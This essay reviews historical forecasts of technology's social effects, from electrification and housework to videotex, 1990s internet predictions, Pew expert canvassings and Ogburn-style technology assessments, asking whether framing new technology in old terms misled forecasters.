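Factories partly support the claim that describing new technologies in old terms misled people. For about ten years, owners treated the motor as a replacement for the steam engine. Spaulding thought they kept the old system's faults because they did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power within the plant. But his proposal was published in 1891, engineers were debating unit drive by 1895, and productivity took off more than twenty years later. Most of the delay came after the better idea was available, while owners could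 not yet use it profitably. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared this delay with the slow effect of computers on productivity, and writers on AI have since borrowed the comparison.

The engineers paid less attention to who would gain, though Edison, in a 1926 interview quoted in the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future*, called machinery "the greatest of emancipators" because it would release people from "mere motor-tasks". Damron found that electrification raised the wages of a mill's best-paid men by about 4.5% and of its best-paid women by about 3.5%, and did nothing for the worst-paid of either sex. This fits with motors replacing unskilled work such as hauling materials, as Edison expected, but the people who did that work saw no rise in wages. In the 1920s textile workers also complained of the "stretch-out", in which managers made them tend more machines.

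### Less work for the housewife

Edison's associate Arthur Kennelly wrote an early article on the electric home for Scribner's Magazine in 1889. The passage that the historian Graeme Gooday quotes in *Electricity as the Future* praises the "rapid progress" electricity had already made in serving the household, but does not forecast less housework. Other writers of the period did forecast it. According to *Electrical futures past*, electrical writers and novelists borrowed from Jules Verne and Edward Bellamy to describe a future in which gadgets met people's practical needs, and they hoped their predictions would help bring that future about. Much of the hardware they described did arrive.

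Edison (1912) made a more specific forecast in *The Woman of the Future*, an interview with *Good Housekeeping*. He said that the housewife would become "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic laborer", that the home would need less of her attention, and that much of women's energy would go into "broader, more constructive fields". He gave no date or number of hours.

The appliances needed wiring, and the share of American homes with electricity rose from 10% in 1910 to 70% in 1930, according to Scientific American's *The Science and Art of Electricity, 1914*. *Time Spent in Housework*, a 1974 Scientific American article by the sociologist Joann Vanek, compared housework in the 1920s with housework half a century later. Employed women were spending less time on it than their mothers and grandmothers had, but women without jobs were spending just as much.

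Vanek's figures for the earlier period came from week-long diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected from homemakers between 1924 and 1932. Many of these women lived in the country, and Damron notes that only 10% of farms had electricity by 1930, so most of the farm women must have worked without it. In effect, Vanek was comparing housework before and after the machines arrived.

Vanek had used only the published tables, but Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the original diaries, many of which have turned up in the National Archives. They compared these diaries with more recent ones and rejected Vanek's conclusion.

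The economist Valerie Ramey's results fall in between. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* reports that full-time housewives cut their housework by a further seven hours a week after 1965. But when Ramey included everyone else's housework and adjusted for household size, the total had stayed about the same since 1900.

These researchers disagree partly because they count different people. Women's average housework hours fall when more women take jobs, even if full-time housewives work as much as before. A household's total can stay level if husbands take on the housework their wives give up. The findings of Vanek and Ramey count against Edison if he meant the next thirty or forty years, but Gershuny and Harms provide some support if he meant the next century.

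In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan accepts that drudgery such as hauling wood, carrying water and beating rugs had gone, but finds that housewives in 1960 or 1980 worked about as many hours as those of 1910 to 1930. She explains that husbands, children and servants had done many of these chores. Suppose a home needed 70 hours of work a week in 1910, of which the wife did 50 and a laundress and the children did 20. If machines cut the total to 50 and the wife now does everything, she still works 50 hours.

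The New-York Historical Society's *housework and electricity* describes how many servants lost their jobs and some middle-class women who had enjoyed leisure came to spend most of their time running appliances. Ramey found that housewives of the 1960s spent less time than earlier ones on cooking and clothes and more on caring for other people.

The electricity industry's sales material contained a clue to this outcome. In 1912 the National Electric Light Association, the utilities' trade body, published a guide to home appliances that promised wealthy households "a tireless electric servant-of-all-work" and mentioned how hard it was to find good domestic help. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electric Appliances for the 1912 Home* quotes the passage. The guide described the appliance in old terms, but anyone who took the comparison seriously could have asked what would happen to human servants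 and who would operate the electric one. Edison's "domestic engineer" was a newer idea, but it led him to expect a lighter working week that full-time housewives did not get for decades.

His forecast about "broader fields" was more accurate. Women eventually took paid jobs in very large numbers, a change that Wells had missed. However, electricity may have contributed in a different way. Damron cites a 2022 study by Vidart, who argues that electrification drew skilled women into paid work by raising the pay for skill. If so, a forecaster who considered only the kitchen would have missed this cause.

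### Power lines and the countryside

Professional electricians imagined only modest social change. In *When Old Technologies Were New*, Carolyn Marvin reads much of their late nineteenth-century writing as a wish for a world in which the familiar classes remained and electricians had more respect. They noticed threats to family life and class distinctions, but mostly reported them as odd anecdotes at the edges of their journals, which a sample of formal forecasts would leave out.

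In the 1920s politicians, social scientists and Henry Ford expected much more of electricity. They blamed steam for drawing factories and workers into crowded cities, and reasoned that power lines could let industry move back out. *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, in Invention & Technology, describes their plans and the results.

Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, proposed a scheme called Giant Power in 1925. Huge power stations at the coal mines in the west of the state would send electricity to the industrial east, with branch lines to small cities and rural communities on the way. He told the legislature that electricity would reverse the concentration of industry and the growth of slums. He also predicted that it would enter "the daily life of every man, woman and child in America", which it did.

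Pinchot also warned that private companies would link their lines across state borders and form a monopoly that no state could control. Holding companies did come to run large regional networks and largely escaped regulation by towns, as David and Wright describe, though this was well under way when he spoke.

Ford acted on his forecast. He wanted to break up the cities and have people farm for about 25 days a year and make things in villages for the rest. By 1924 he had small plants along the Rouge River near Detroit, several of them in converted mills. Seventeen men made screws and carburettor parts at Nankin, 25 made taps and dies at Plymouth, 150 women made generator parts at Phoenix, and 350 men made valves at Northville. The four plants together employed 542 people, near the low end of the 500 to 1,000 workers Ford thought enough for a single factory.

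Ford said his costs were lower in the villages than in his main plant. *Invention & Technology*'s historian thinks the villages would probably have shown a loss if Ford had counted unused property and unfinished projects. Ford also bid for a government dam on the Tennessee River, where he imagined a chain of towns 75 miles long, but the government turned him down.

In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the critic Lewis Mumford made the most thorough case that factories could be small and scattered, with some manufacturing perhaps done on farms. He saw that unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, meant machines no longer had to cluster around a belt. But unit drive also removed limits on how large a factory could grow, and Devine notes that engineers began to describe very large factory buildings as electric drive spread. Because the same flexibility allowed both small and large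 plants, a forecaster needed some other reason to expect small ones.

Cheaper power gave factory owners little reason to move to villages. Energy was at most about 3% of the cost of most products, so an owner who moved for the electricity could easily spend more on finding skilled workers or shipping parts than the move saved. Like Wells, the reformers looked for what had shaped cities. They settled on steam, but many other things also kept industry in cities.

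Electricity also helped cities grow denser. It ran lifts, lit the interiors of tall buildings and powered the subways that brought workers to them. Private utilities had little interest in rural lines, which made less money, so few farms had electricity in 1930, when most homes did.

Econometric evidence also counts against those who expected electricity to disperse the population. Damron cites a 2021 study by Gaggl and colleagues, which found that electrification moved workers out of agriculture. Ford had hoped his workers would stay farmers, and Joseph Hart, an editor at the social science magazine *The Survey*, had expected electricity to take people back to the land. The farm population was already shrinking in the 1920s, so electricity added to an existing trend.

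Hart and Pinchot both said that the benefits depended on public control of the power grid, and Pennsylvania never built Giant Power, so the dispersers could argue that nobody tried their plan. That is a fair defence of their politics but a weaker defence of their forecast, because Ford did try dispersal, with plenty of money, and the findings on agriculture suggest that electricity did not keep people on the land.

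Cotton mills did move to the South in these years, and from 1905 the Southern Power Company invested in mills there to create customers for its electricity. But 82% of North Carolina's mills were still using steam in 1905, so the move can't have depended on power lines. The mills were also large employers, very unlike the workshops of farmer-mechanics that Ford had in mind. Homes and offices later spread out too, although cars and telephones had a large part in that. The forecasters who predicted dispersal were wrong about the direction industry would take for at least a generation. They also greatly overestimated the size of the effect and gave no dates that anyone could check.

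Pinchot and Mumford described electrification in new terms, not as a cleaner version of steam power. Pinchot insisted that electricity would outdo steam, and Mumford called the coming age "neotechnic" to distinguish it from the age of coal. Yet they predicted the social changes less accurately than the electricians who expected the class order to survive. We would expect the opposite if old terms kept people from seeing social changes.

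However, these forecasters were few, and they were not independent. Pinchot, Hart and Mumford all wrote for two special issues of *The Survey*, in 1924 and 1925. Mumford admitted in a preface that the contributors were nostalgic. One lived in a Brooklyn flat and wrote wistfully of Connecticut villages. Ford spoke in the same way about his parents' farm. They may have chosen their new vocabulary because they already wanted a return to the countryside, in which case that wish explains their mistaken predictions better than their vocabulary does.

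In 1926 Edison predicted a city of skyscrapers with helicopters flying between them, buses in the streets, and scientifically trained managers instead of politicians. He was wrong about the helicopters and the managers but right that big cities would survive.

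## The internet: archived predictions and later reviews of them

Pinchot and Mumford were right that electricity would outdo steam, but mostly wrong about how that would change cities. By contrast, the Institute for the Future's researchers, in their 1982 report on videotex, backed a home computer network technology that failed, but many of the social changes they expected from it happened anyway.

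### The right effects from the wrong device

In *Teletext and videotex in the United States*, Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues (1982) studied both services for the institute. Videotex ran both ways over a telephone line or cable, while broadcasters sent teletext one way to televisions. Backing them was reasonable at the time, since Library Technology Guides (1982) reported that more than 50 American experiments with them were under way.

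Videotex never became popular, which Pew Research Center blames on slow connections and the lack of common standards. Yet about four in ten American households had internet access by 2000, close to the 40% that videotex was forecast to reach. Whether the forecast was correct depends on the definition of videotex. Walton (1982) explains in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* that these services had no single accepted name, and that the researchers sometimes used "videotex" for any system that brought electronic information into the home. The internet fits that description, but it is not the service they expected companies to sell.

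Some people saw at once that the device was in trouble. *HUMAN-NETS Digest V5 #73* (Pleasant, 1982), an issue of a mailing list, reprinted the New York Times story about the study with a reply from Lauren Weinstein, a computer specialist who had teletext equipment at home for a trial. Weinstein pointed out that the British version of videotex had become mainly a business service. The screen held only 24 lines of 40 characters, too little for most advertisers, so customers would have to pay. A data call also tied up the family's only telephone. Most trials had been free, and he expected interest to fall once companies charged for the service.

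Weinstein was right about videotex, but was "always amused" by studies that predicted such technologies would greatly change people's way of life. Those predictions were the more accurate part of the forecast. Weinstein objected that the service was slow and expensive and had a small screen, and a faster, cheaper network would remove nearly all of these objections.

The Pew comparison lists seven 1982 projections that had roughly come true some thirty years later. The 1982 researchers expected more people to work at home, and readers to get news only on the subjects they chose. They also expected home banking to make branches less important, music and video to arrive on demand, and new jobs to appear in managing information. They thought people would form relationships around shared interests and that ties with their traditional peers might weaken. They warned that the system would carry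 "a stream of information out of the home" about what people liked and did.

The three predictions Pew counted as wrong were regular electronic referenda, the end of the two-party system, and a home computer that orders paper towels every week. Seven out of ten doesn't show how often the forecasters were right overall, because a Pew writer picked the ten items from a book of more than 300 pages. The 1982 newspaper stories contain other forecasts that did worse. The researchers thought the extended family might revive because elderly relatives could earn money at a terminal. They also thought shoppers would control factories directly by ordering exactly what they needed, and that employers would want more generalists and fewer specialists.

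They also predicted home working too early, for 1998. Most office workers still went to an office until the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

The forecasts about daily life held up even though videotex failed, because they depended only on some cheap way to exchange information from home. John Carty's 1892 forecast about the electric trolley held up for a similar reason, since the car had much the same effects. The researchers had also looked for side effects, which they called "transformative effects", using older technologies as a guide. They noted that television was meant to entertain but also affected children in ways nobody had planned, and that the car had changed the design of cities and even of hospital emergency rooms. These comparisons drew their attention to second-order effects, the reverse of what the claim about horseless carriages predicts.

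### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly says in The Technium that "two-way" covered only traffic between customers and big providers such as Disney, which suggests that the vocabulary of 1982 limited what the researchers foresaw. His point is partly unfair, because they expected people to use videotex to send each other messages, find friends and band together as voters. But in the published accounts of their work, companies supply nearly all the content, and the researchers don't seem to have expected ordinary people to write, film and publish most of what other people would look at.

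The old model of a publisher and its customers may well explain that omission, because an alternative already existed in the mailing list that received Weinstein's reply, where any subscriber could write to all the others. But few people had seen such a list. According to Pew, the ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, had fewer than 300 host computers in 1982, mostly at universities, government agencies and the military. The researchers may instead have thought that only computer specialists would use such lists.

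The study also described most parts of the business model that later paid for social media. The researchers thought that how fast videotex spread would depend mainly on advertisers, whose money would lower the price for users. They expected the system to collect data on people's behaviour and warned of "new dangers of manipulation or social engineering" for political or economic gain. Neither newspaper account shows them connecting these three ideas.

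### What the press predicted in the early 1990s

Within about ten years, journalists and technologists were writing about a real network, under names such as "the information superhighway". Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that 1,000 people made about it between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson and 65 students collected them in 2003 from well-connected insiders and ordinary users, looking for phrases that signal a prediction, most often the word "will". The database is useful for finding out whether anybody foresaw a particular effect, but less useful for measuring how common an idea was, since the collectors did not draw a random sample of opinion.

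*Forecasting the Internet*, a smaller study by Book and Frontani from 2002, is easier to assess. It applied the method de Sola Pool had used to study forecasts about the telephone to 244 statements, mostly from 1993 to 1995. The statements came from the New York Times, *Wired*, other publications and *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab. The appendix prints at least eight of them twice, so the sample is slightly smaller than 244. The sample also leans heavily towards *Wired*, whose contributors often had a stake in the technology.

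Book and Frontani sorted the statements into four types. The first predicted only how people would use the internet, the second predicted a use and the social change that would result, and the third predicted a social change without naming a particular use. The fourth covered everything else. The internet predictions tended to focus more on uses and less on social change than de Sola Pool's 186 telephone predictions, but the difference was not significant.

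They did not grade the predictions, because they thought most were too vague to measure. A few included numbers and dates. Vinton Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet, expected 300 million users by the end of the decade, and Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000. About 400 million people were online in 2000, and a billion were by around 2005. Dave Chalk, a Canadian technology commentator, predicted in 1995 that 5% of retail purchases would be online by the end of the decade. In the United States the share was about 1% in 2000 and reached 5% only in the early 2010s. All three were right about the direction, but Negroponte and Chalk were several years early.

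Forecasters predicted shopping more often than any other use. They also expected publishing to change, with books that anyone could read over the network and record companies that sent music straight to a customer's stereo. Richard Sclove, who ran a public policy research centre, said in 1994 that "cyberspace is going to finish what Wal-Mart started" by putting more small shops out of business.

Book and Frontani found surprisingly few predictions about privacy and list only two under that heading. One was very good. In 1994 the lawyer Stewart Baker wrote in *Wired* that the biggest threats to privacy would come from "what we reveal willingly". The appendix lists several other warnings under different headings. Steven Levy wrote in an article on electronic money that everything a person did "could be recorded forever", and John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,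 feared that the government would log every call and e-mail without a warrant.

The best-known sceptic was Clifford Stoll, whose Newsweek essay of February 1995 mocked Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Stoll asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He thought the network had no trustworthy way to send money and, more importantly, no salespeople.

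### Malls, Wal-Mart and many-to-many communication

Both skeptics and optimists compared the internet to a mall. The comparison seems to have misled Stoll, who considered what malls sold and how they sold it, and concluded that people wouldn't shop online. Esther Dyson, a technology analyst, thought instead about why people went to malls. She wrote in July 1995 that online spaces would become places to meet people, just as malls had added rides and cafes, and this was a good forecast of a social use.

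Dyson also expected that much of the money people seemed to pay for content would go to middlemen who filtered it and guaranteed it was authentic. Most forecasters at the time expected middlemen to disappear. Here too she reasoned from ordinary commerce, and the big online shops and app stores later proved her right.

Some writers had the concept that Kelly found missing from the 1982 study. James Cappio wrote in *Wired* in June 1994 about "many-to-many communication", in which people could provide information as easily as they consumed it. He correctly predicted that people living far apart would use it to form groups. He also reasoned that if anybody could make art and send it to anyone, nobody would need an entertainment industry. Many people now publish their own videos, but the entertainment industry still exists.

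Barlow went furthest in rejecting old terms. He argued in 1994 that lawmakers could no more adapt intellectual property law to digital works than stretch real estate law to cover broadcasting. Music copying badly hurt record companies for a decade, but copyright survived, and most listeners now use licensed streaming services, either paid or supported by advertisements.

Dyson and Sclove described the internet in terms of shops, and their social forecasts were better than those of Cappio and Barlow, who insisted that it was something new. Four writers prove very little, especially since we chose them knowing how things turned out. But the sample includes forecasts in both old and new terms, and those in new terms don't look better.

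### What is hard to find

Book and Frontani also listed effects that forecasters had missed. They found almost no predictions about advertising or internet service providers, and none that online shopping would make package-delivery firms so successful, that the US Postal Service would have a financial crisis, or that companies' long-distance telephone bills would fall sharply. Most of these are indirect effects on other industries, which a writer in *Wired* had little reason to study.

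The list also depends on when the review was written. In 2002, millions of Americans reached the internet through service providers such as America Online, and Book and Frontani considered it a serious omission that nobody had foreseen the power of these companies. A few years later those people had broadband and no longer needed America Online. Social media is not on the list because hardly any existed in 2002.

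Other forecasts look more accurate now than when they were made. Paul Saffo, of the Institute for the Future, said in 1995 that the web would deliver "community with vengeance" and that people might find they didn't want it. In 1993 Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, worried that networks might addict people to "electronic narcotics" built on instant gratification, and that large corporations might decide the content. Both forecasts would have sounded gloomy in 2002, but many people would now accept them as descriptions of social media.

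Nobody in the sample described the business model of social media, in which a company offers people a free service for talking to their friends, records what they reveal, and sells advertisers the chance to reach them. Several people described parts of it. Dyson expected companies to give content away to attract attention. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who studied online marketing, thought in 1994 that the internet might not develop further unless someone measured its users carefully. Baker saw that people would give up their privacy voluntarily.

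In 1993 the novelist Michael Crichton imagined having software agents that would search databases and assemble a front page for him, and Negroponte had much the same idea. They were right that software would select the news, but they expected it to serve the reader. On social media, the company chooses what each person sees, and it earns more if the person stays longer. Wells had similarly predicted motorways but was wrong about who would build them.

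The advertising business needed many millions of users and inventions that did not yet exist, so forecasters' lack of knowledge explains this gap at least as well as their use of old terms does. The evidence for the gap is also limited, because a forecast absent from 244 statements could still be among the other 4,200.

### Asking experts about 2020

Since 2004, Pew Research Center and Elon University have run "expert canvassings", opt-in surveys of experts that do not represent any wider population. Four were about life in 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) compared a selection of the answers with what had happened.

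| Canvassing | Statement about 2020, shortened | Response | Situation in 2020, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Mobile communications are available anywhere at very low cost | 56% agreed | Mobile internet covered 93% of people, but prices varied enormously |
| 2005–06 | English displaces some languages | 57% disagreed | The doubters were roughly right, though 61% of websites used English |
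| 2007–08 | People are more tolerant, largely thanks to the internet | 56% disagreed | Many worried that the internet had made people more closed-minded |
| 2007–08 | Work and personal time merge, and people benefit | 56% agreed | Largely true, partly because of the pandemic |
| 2007–08 | Virtual worlds and augmented reality are popular | 55% agreed | Not yet |
| 2009–10 | The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 81% agreed | Unclear, with evidence on both sides |
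| 2009–10 | Institutions are much more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed | Mixed |
| 2011 | Western technology firms must help protect citizens from their governments | 51% agreed | Neither this nor the opposite had happened |

The experts' two largest majorities backed two of the most hopeful statements, and by 2020 both looked doubtful. The experts did better when they were sceptical, as they were about tolerance and English. With only eight statements, this could be chance, but one participant, the futurist Jamais Cascio, similarly recalled in 2020 that many of his colleagues had been "simply too optimistic".

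The experts chose to take part, and different groups answered each time, so a rise from 56% to 81% does not show how opinion changed. Pew and Elon wrote both the statements and the review.

A bigger problem is that most of the statements combine several claims. The full statement on work was that knowledge workers would *willingly* give up the boundary between work and personal time, and that this would be good for them. The reviewers call the prediction "indisputably true", citing the pandemic, but workers whose offices had closed had not given it up willingly. Someone who expected the boundary to disappear but thought this would make people miserable had no obvious way to answer.

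Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. An expert could reject the statement on tolerance because they expected no change, less tolerance, or more tolerance for reasons other than the internet. The 56% who disagreed probably include all three groups, so we can't tell how many foresaw the hostility that followed.

The reviewers also interviewed nine of the original participants, picking several because their answers had held up. David Clark, an MIT researcher who helped build the internet, had expected local languages to flourish online. In 2020 he explained his reasoning, saying that a thousand entrepreneurs could translate a web page into Chinese more easily than a billion Chinese people could learn English. We can learn from such interviews how some good forecasters reasoned, but not how experts in general did.

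Clark also helps explain why it is hard to predict when changes will happen. He said that engineers knew in the mid-1980s that the internet could carry video, but had to wait for enough capacity. Institutions changed even more slowly. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, wrote in 2009–10 that by 2020 people would be well on the way to governing and educating themselves without waiting for institutions to respond. Ten years later, he was surprised at how slowly this had happened. He blamed inertia more than opposition, and predicted that the change would take another ten years.

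### A technology of the mind

The statement about intelligence came from an argument between two writers. In 2008 Nicholas Carr asked in The Atlantic whether Google was making people stupid, and suggested that easy searching and constant distraction were damaging their ability to concentrate. A year later Cascio replied in the same magazine that people were also getting better at solving new problems and finding meaning in confusion. Pew and Elon turned the dispute into a choice between two predictions. The first was that the internet would make people smarter by 2020 and Carr was wrong. The second was that it would not, and might even lower their IQs, and Carr was right. Only 16% chose the second.

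In 2020 Carr thought that the research since then had supported him. Cascio thought that they had both been arguing about the wrong thing. He said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, because futurists had seen the internet as "a technology of the mind" and taken "mind" to mean "intelligence". Popular tools of the 2000s such as blogs and news feeds made information easier to find, so futurists thought of the internet as a medium for information, but Facebook and Twitter turned out to matter more than Google. Cascio now thinks the internet is mainly a medium for interaction, and that it is better at manipulating emotion than at spreading knowledge.

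This is the best modern evidence that putting a technology in a familiar category can hide its social effects. An information medium resembles a library or an encyclopedia, and people don't usually worry that a library will make its readers angry with each other. Cascio also admits that futurists could have seen the evidence, because people had been using chat programs since before the web. If futurists had the relevant facts and ignored them, a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

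But others had put the internet in the right category long before and still did not foresee the anger. Negroponte wrote in 1995 that the value of a network was "less about information and more about community", and noted that e-mail was the largest single use of France's Minitel service. He concluded optimistically that thirty million retired Americans could share their knowledge with the young and "close the generation gap with a few keystrokes".

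Cascio's explanation is also a recollection, and the wording of the question may have contributed to the miss. The experts had to choose between two statements about intelligence, so emotion was an unlisted effect, one that no item on a forecaster's list covers. Some of them might have mentioned anger or loneliness if anyone had asked. Susan Mernit, a former executive at Yahoo and America Online, gave the reviewers another reason: the need for approval that now drives so much online behaviour was "unimaginable in 2008". Facebook introduced its "like" button in 2009.

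Cascio described a second mistake, unrelated to categories. Futurists had correctly predicted that the internet would help marginalized people find each other and form communities, but they assumed this was good and forgot that some groups are marginalized because they are harmful. Journalists who expected the telephone to defeat crime had made the same kind of error.

Christine Boese, who worked in digital media, came closer than most. Her 1998 dissertation was about arguments in online communities, where she had noticed that people retreated into groups that agreed with them, came out to fight with outsiders, and retreated again, and that each round made their views more extreme. In the 2007–08 canvassing she predicted that the internet would polarize people, because bigots would find more support online than they could in person.

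She was right about the direction of the change but badly underestimated its size. She assumed the quarrels would stay online, because good manners restrain people who meet face to face. She did not foresee that Americans would also live in what she calls "bifurcated realities" offline. She blames social media's ranked feeds, which were not yet powerful when she answered, and cable news, particularly Fox News, so even on her account the internet was only part of the cause.

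Boese adds that acceptance of gay couples grew very quickly in the same years, helped by online communities. A judge scoring the statement that "social tolerance has advanced significantly" would first have to decide whose tolerance to measure, and towards whom.

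## Official attempts to forecast social effects

The experts whom Pew and Elon University asked about the internet and intelligence had little reason to mention anger, because they weren't asked about it. One remedy is to go through every part of social life and ask how a new technology will affect it. Between 1930 and 1995 American officials sponsored several attempts to do this. The people who carried them out were looking for second-order effects, so their results show how much a deliberate search helps forecasters find them.

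### A hundred and fifty effects of radio

William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, developed the method. He directed the research for President Herbert Hoover's Committee on Social Trends, which published *Recent Social Trends* in 1933. He wrote the book's chapter on inventions with S. Colum Gilfillan, who had predicted in 1912 that people would have home theatres by 1930.

Ogburn distinguished the use of an invention from its effects, as Godin explains in *Innovation Without the Word* (2010). Use begins when somebody adopts the invention, while effects come later and depend on how many people use it. Ogburn wrote that one person driving through a city has no particular social effect, but when tens of thousands cross at the same junction there are accidents, and then campaigns to prevent them. He called the later changes in institutions "derivative effects", roughly what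 are now called second-order effects.

Ogburn applied the method by taking one invention, listing its uses, and then looking for the changes those uses would cause in each main part of society. He was willing to follow long chains of causes. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he enjoyed speculating about a link between the tin can and the falling birth rate.

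Ogburn and Gilfillan listed 150 effects of radio under eleven headings, including religion, education, occupations and government. They noted that radio gave isolated regions contact with world events and created a new form of advertising. They said it also favoured contraltos over sopranos, discouraged less able preachers and encouraged morning exercises "a bit". No forecast about the telephone or the car covered nearly as much of everyday life.

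Most entries in the 1933 list of radio's effects describe changes that had already begun, since regular broadcasting was more than ten years old by then. Only some also work as forecasts. One good forecast was that presidents would use radio appeals to put pressure on legislatures. Franklin Roosevelt began his "fireside chats" within months.

The entries on political speech did worse. Ogburn and Gilfillan thought radio made campaign speeches more logical and reduced appeals to the prejudices of local groups. By the late 1930s Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, was broadcasting antisemitic speeches to a national audience. A defender could reply that Coughlin's appeal was not local, and that another entry does mention nationalist propaganda. The list does not show which effect would be larger, so a reader in 1933 could not have learned from it whether radio would make politics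 calmer or more dangerous.

Gilfillan later defined an invention's effect more strictly, as what remains after subtracting what people would have done without it, using its substitutes. The radio list doesn't make this subtraction. It includes the decline in the market for pianos, with the comment that radio "may be a factor", but phonographs and cars also competed for the money and evenings families had once spent on a piano.

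### Thirteen inventions for Roosevelt

Ogburn next directed *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937) for the federal National Resources Committee. This project looked further ahead, trying to identify inventions that would affect American life over the next 10 to 25 years. Time's *Whither Technology?* reported that Roosevelt took the 450,000-word document on a weekend cruise down the Potomac. Inouye and Süsskind (1977) call the report the first modern technology assessment in the title of their article.

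Ogburn thought such forecasts were possible because inventions spread slowly. He and Gilfillan had estimated a median of 33 years from an invention's origin to its readiness for sale. Most inventions that would change the next generation's institutions therefore already existed, and officials had time to study them.

Gilfillan wrote two of the report's chapters, one on predicting inventions and the other on their social effects. He argued that forecasters could expect a "high average of success" if they focused less on single devices. Different inventors often find different ways to do the same job, so a forecaster can predict that the job will be done without knowing how. John Carty's forecast about the trolley and the 1982 videotex report both fit this argument, since other devices brought about several of the social changes they predicted.

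Ogburn and Gilfillan also trusted a forecast more when several inventions pushed society in the same direction. By that rule, a forecaster in 1900 could have been fairly confident that suburbs would grow, because trains, trolleys, telephones and cars all made it easier to live outside the city. But the rule can't be used to date a change, and it would also have supported the mistaken forecasts of small country factories in the 1920s, since power lines, trucks and telephones all seemed to favour them.

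The committee singled out thirteen inventions. About half were common within 25 years, among them television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker. The committee also forecast the cotton picker's social effects well, warning that it could put large numbers of southern farm workers out of work. By the late 1960s machines picked nearly all American cotton, and many of the people who had done that work had moved to cities.

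Other items on the list, such as petrol made from coal and crops grown in trays of nutrients, mattered little. The thirteen did not include radar, the jet engine, antibiotics, nuclear power or the electronic computer, all of which were in use within about ten years. Several of these came out of wartime programs that cut the usual delay to a few years, so a forecaster who relied on a 33-year median would have expected more warning.

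Ogburn was cautious about another of the thirteen, a machine that would print a newspaper at home from a radio signal. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reprints a 1947 passage in which he says he did not know how much people would use it, because an ordinary printed newspaper was a cheap substitute. The machine did not replace the printed newspaper.

### Aeroplanes and the birth rate

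In 1946 Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation* with Jean Adams and Gilfillan. They looked for effects of the aeroplane in 21 areas, including population, the family, cities, religion, health, crime, farming and international relations.

The book's best-known forecast is that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births. Ogburn reasoned that some families had put off having children to afford a car, and that others would do the same to afford an aircraft. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted in Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, wrote of this forecast that "one rubs one's eyes in 'slight' astonishment". Bell also thought that effects in 21 areas were a lot to attribute to a single cause.

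The forecast depended on families buying aircraft, and few did. Even if they had, any effect on births would have been hard to detect. American births rose from under 3 million in 1945 to about 4.3 million in 1957, and a 1% reduction caused by aircraft, about 30,000 births a year, would have gone unnoticed against that increase.

Ogburn made this mistake because he thought of the aeroplane in old terms, as a kind of family car. The comparison led him to predict a second-order effect that did not happen, whereas the claim about horseless carriages would predict that it hid the social consequences from him.

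Bell chose the most ridiculous forecast in the book, but others have judged the book more kindly. In *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*, Dominick Pisano, a Smithsonian curator, credits Ogburn with several insightful predictions and calls him a voice of restraint when the industry's promoters were wildly optimistic. Pisano thinks Ogburn did better than the promoters because he asked what ordinary people thought and felt about flying. Both judgments could be fair, since Ogburn may have been sensible about how far aviation would spread and still have strained to find an effect under every heading. A fixed list of areas encourages this because an empty heading looks like an oversight.

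### Six steps from television to divorce

By the early 1970s the search for such effects was called technology assessment. Joseph Coates, who led a National Science Foundation program that paid for about two dozen large studies, formally defined it in 1976, emphasizing consequences that were "unintended, indirect, or delayed". Alan Porter (1995) reprints a table Coates published in 1971 showing how television might lead to divorce. The table runs roughly as follows.

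| Order | Consequence of television |
|---|---|
| First | People have a new source of entertainment at home |
| Second | They go out less to clubs and bars |
| Third | Neighbours meet less often and know each other less well |
| Fourth | They find it harder to deal with shared problems and feel isolated |
| Fifth | Family members depend on each other for most of their emotional needs |
| Sixth | Some couples can't meet those demands, and divorce |

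Coates made similar tables for the car and the refrigerator, and both also ended in divorce. Porter calls them "semi-serious". The tables show how one effect can cause another, but they would be weak forecasts. If the first step is certain and each later step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the sixth is about 17% (0.7⁵).

Each step could also have a different effect. A family that spends its evenings together might become closer, and neighbours might watch the same programme and talk about it the next day. Americans did divorce more often in the 1970s, but this doesn't confirm the table, because the law, women's pay and attitudes to marriage were changing too. Coates was looking back at inventions that most homes already had, so he could choose the effects that led to a known result, while a forecaster would have to consider all the possible ones.

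### How Congress got its forecasts

In *The Assessment of Technology* (1970), the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks gave a reason for governments to forecast the social effects of technology. He argued that the people who decide how to use a technology usually study its benefits for themselves and have little incentive to look for harm to anyone else. A car maker, for example, has little reason to pay for a study of how cars will affect streetcar passengers.

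Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set its policies. Congressional committees requested most of the studies, which limited the staff's choice of subjects.

One of these was *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982). Committees in both houses of Congress wanted to know how electronic mail and electronic payments would affect the Postal Service and its workers. OTA's staff and contractors wrote working papers and built computer models, which an advisory panel of about thirty people reviewed. The panel included a former vice president of a postal workers' union, a consumer lawyer, managers from telephone and computer companies, and Ithiel de Sola Pool, who was then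 finishing his study of old forecasts about the telephone. The staff revised the report after the review and took responsibility for the result. The work took more than three years.

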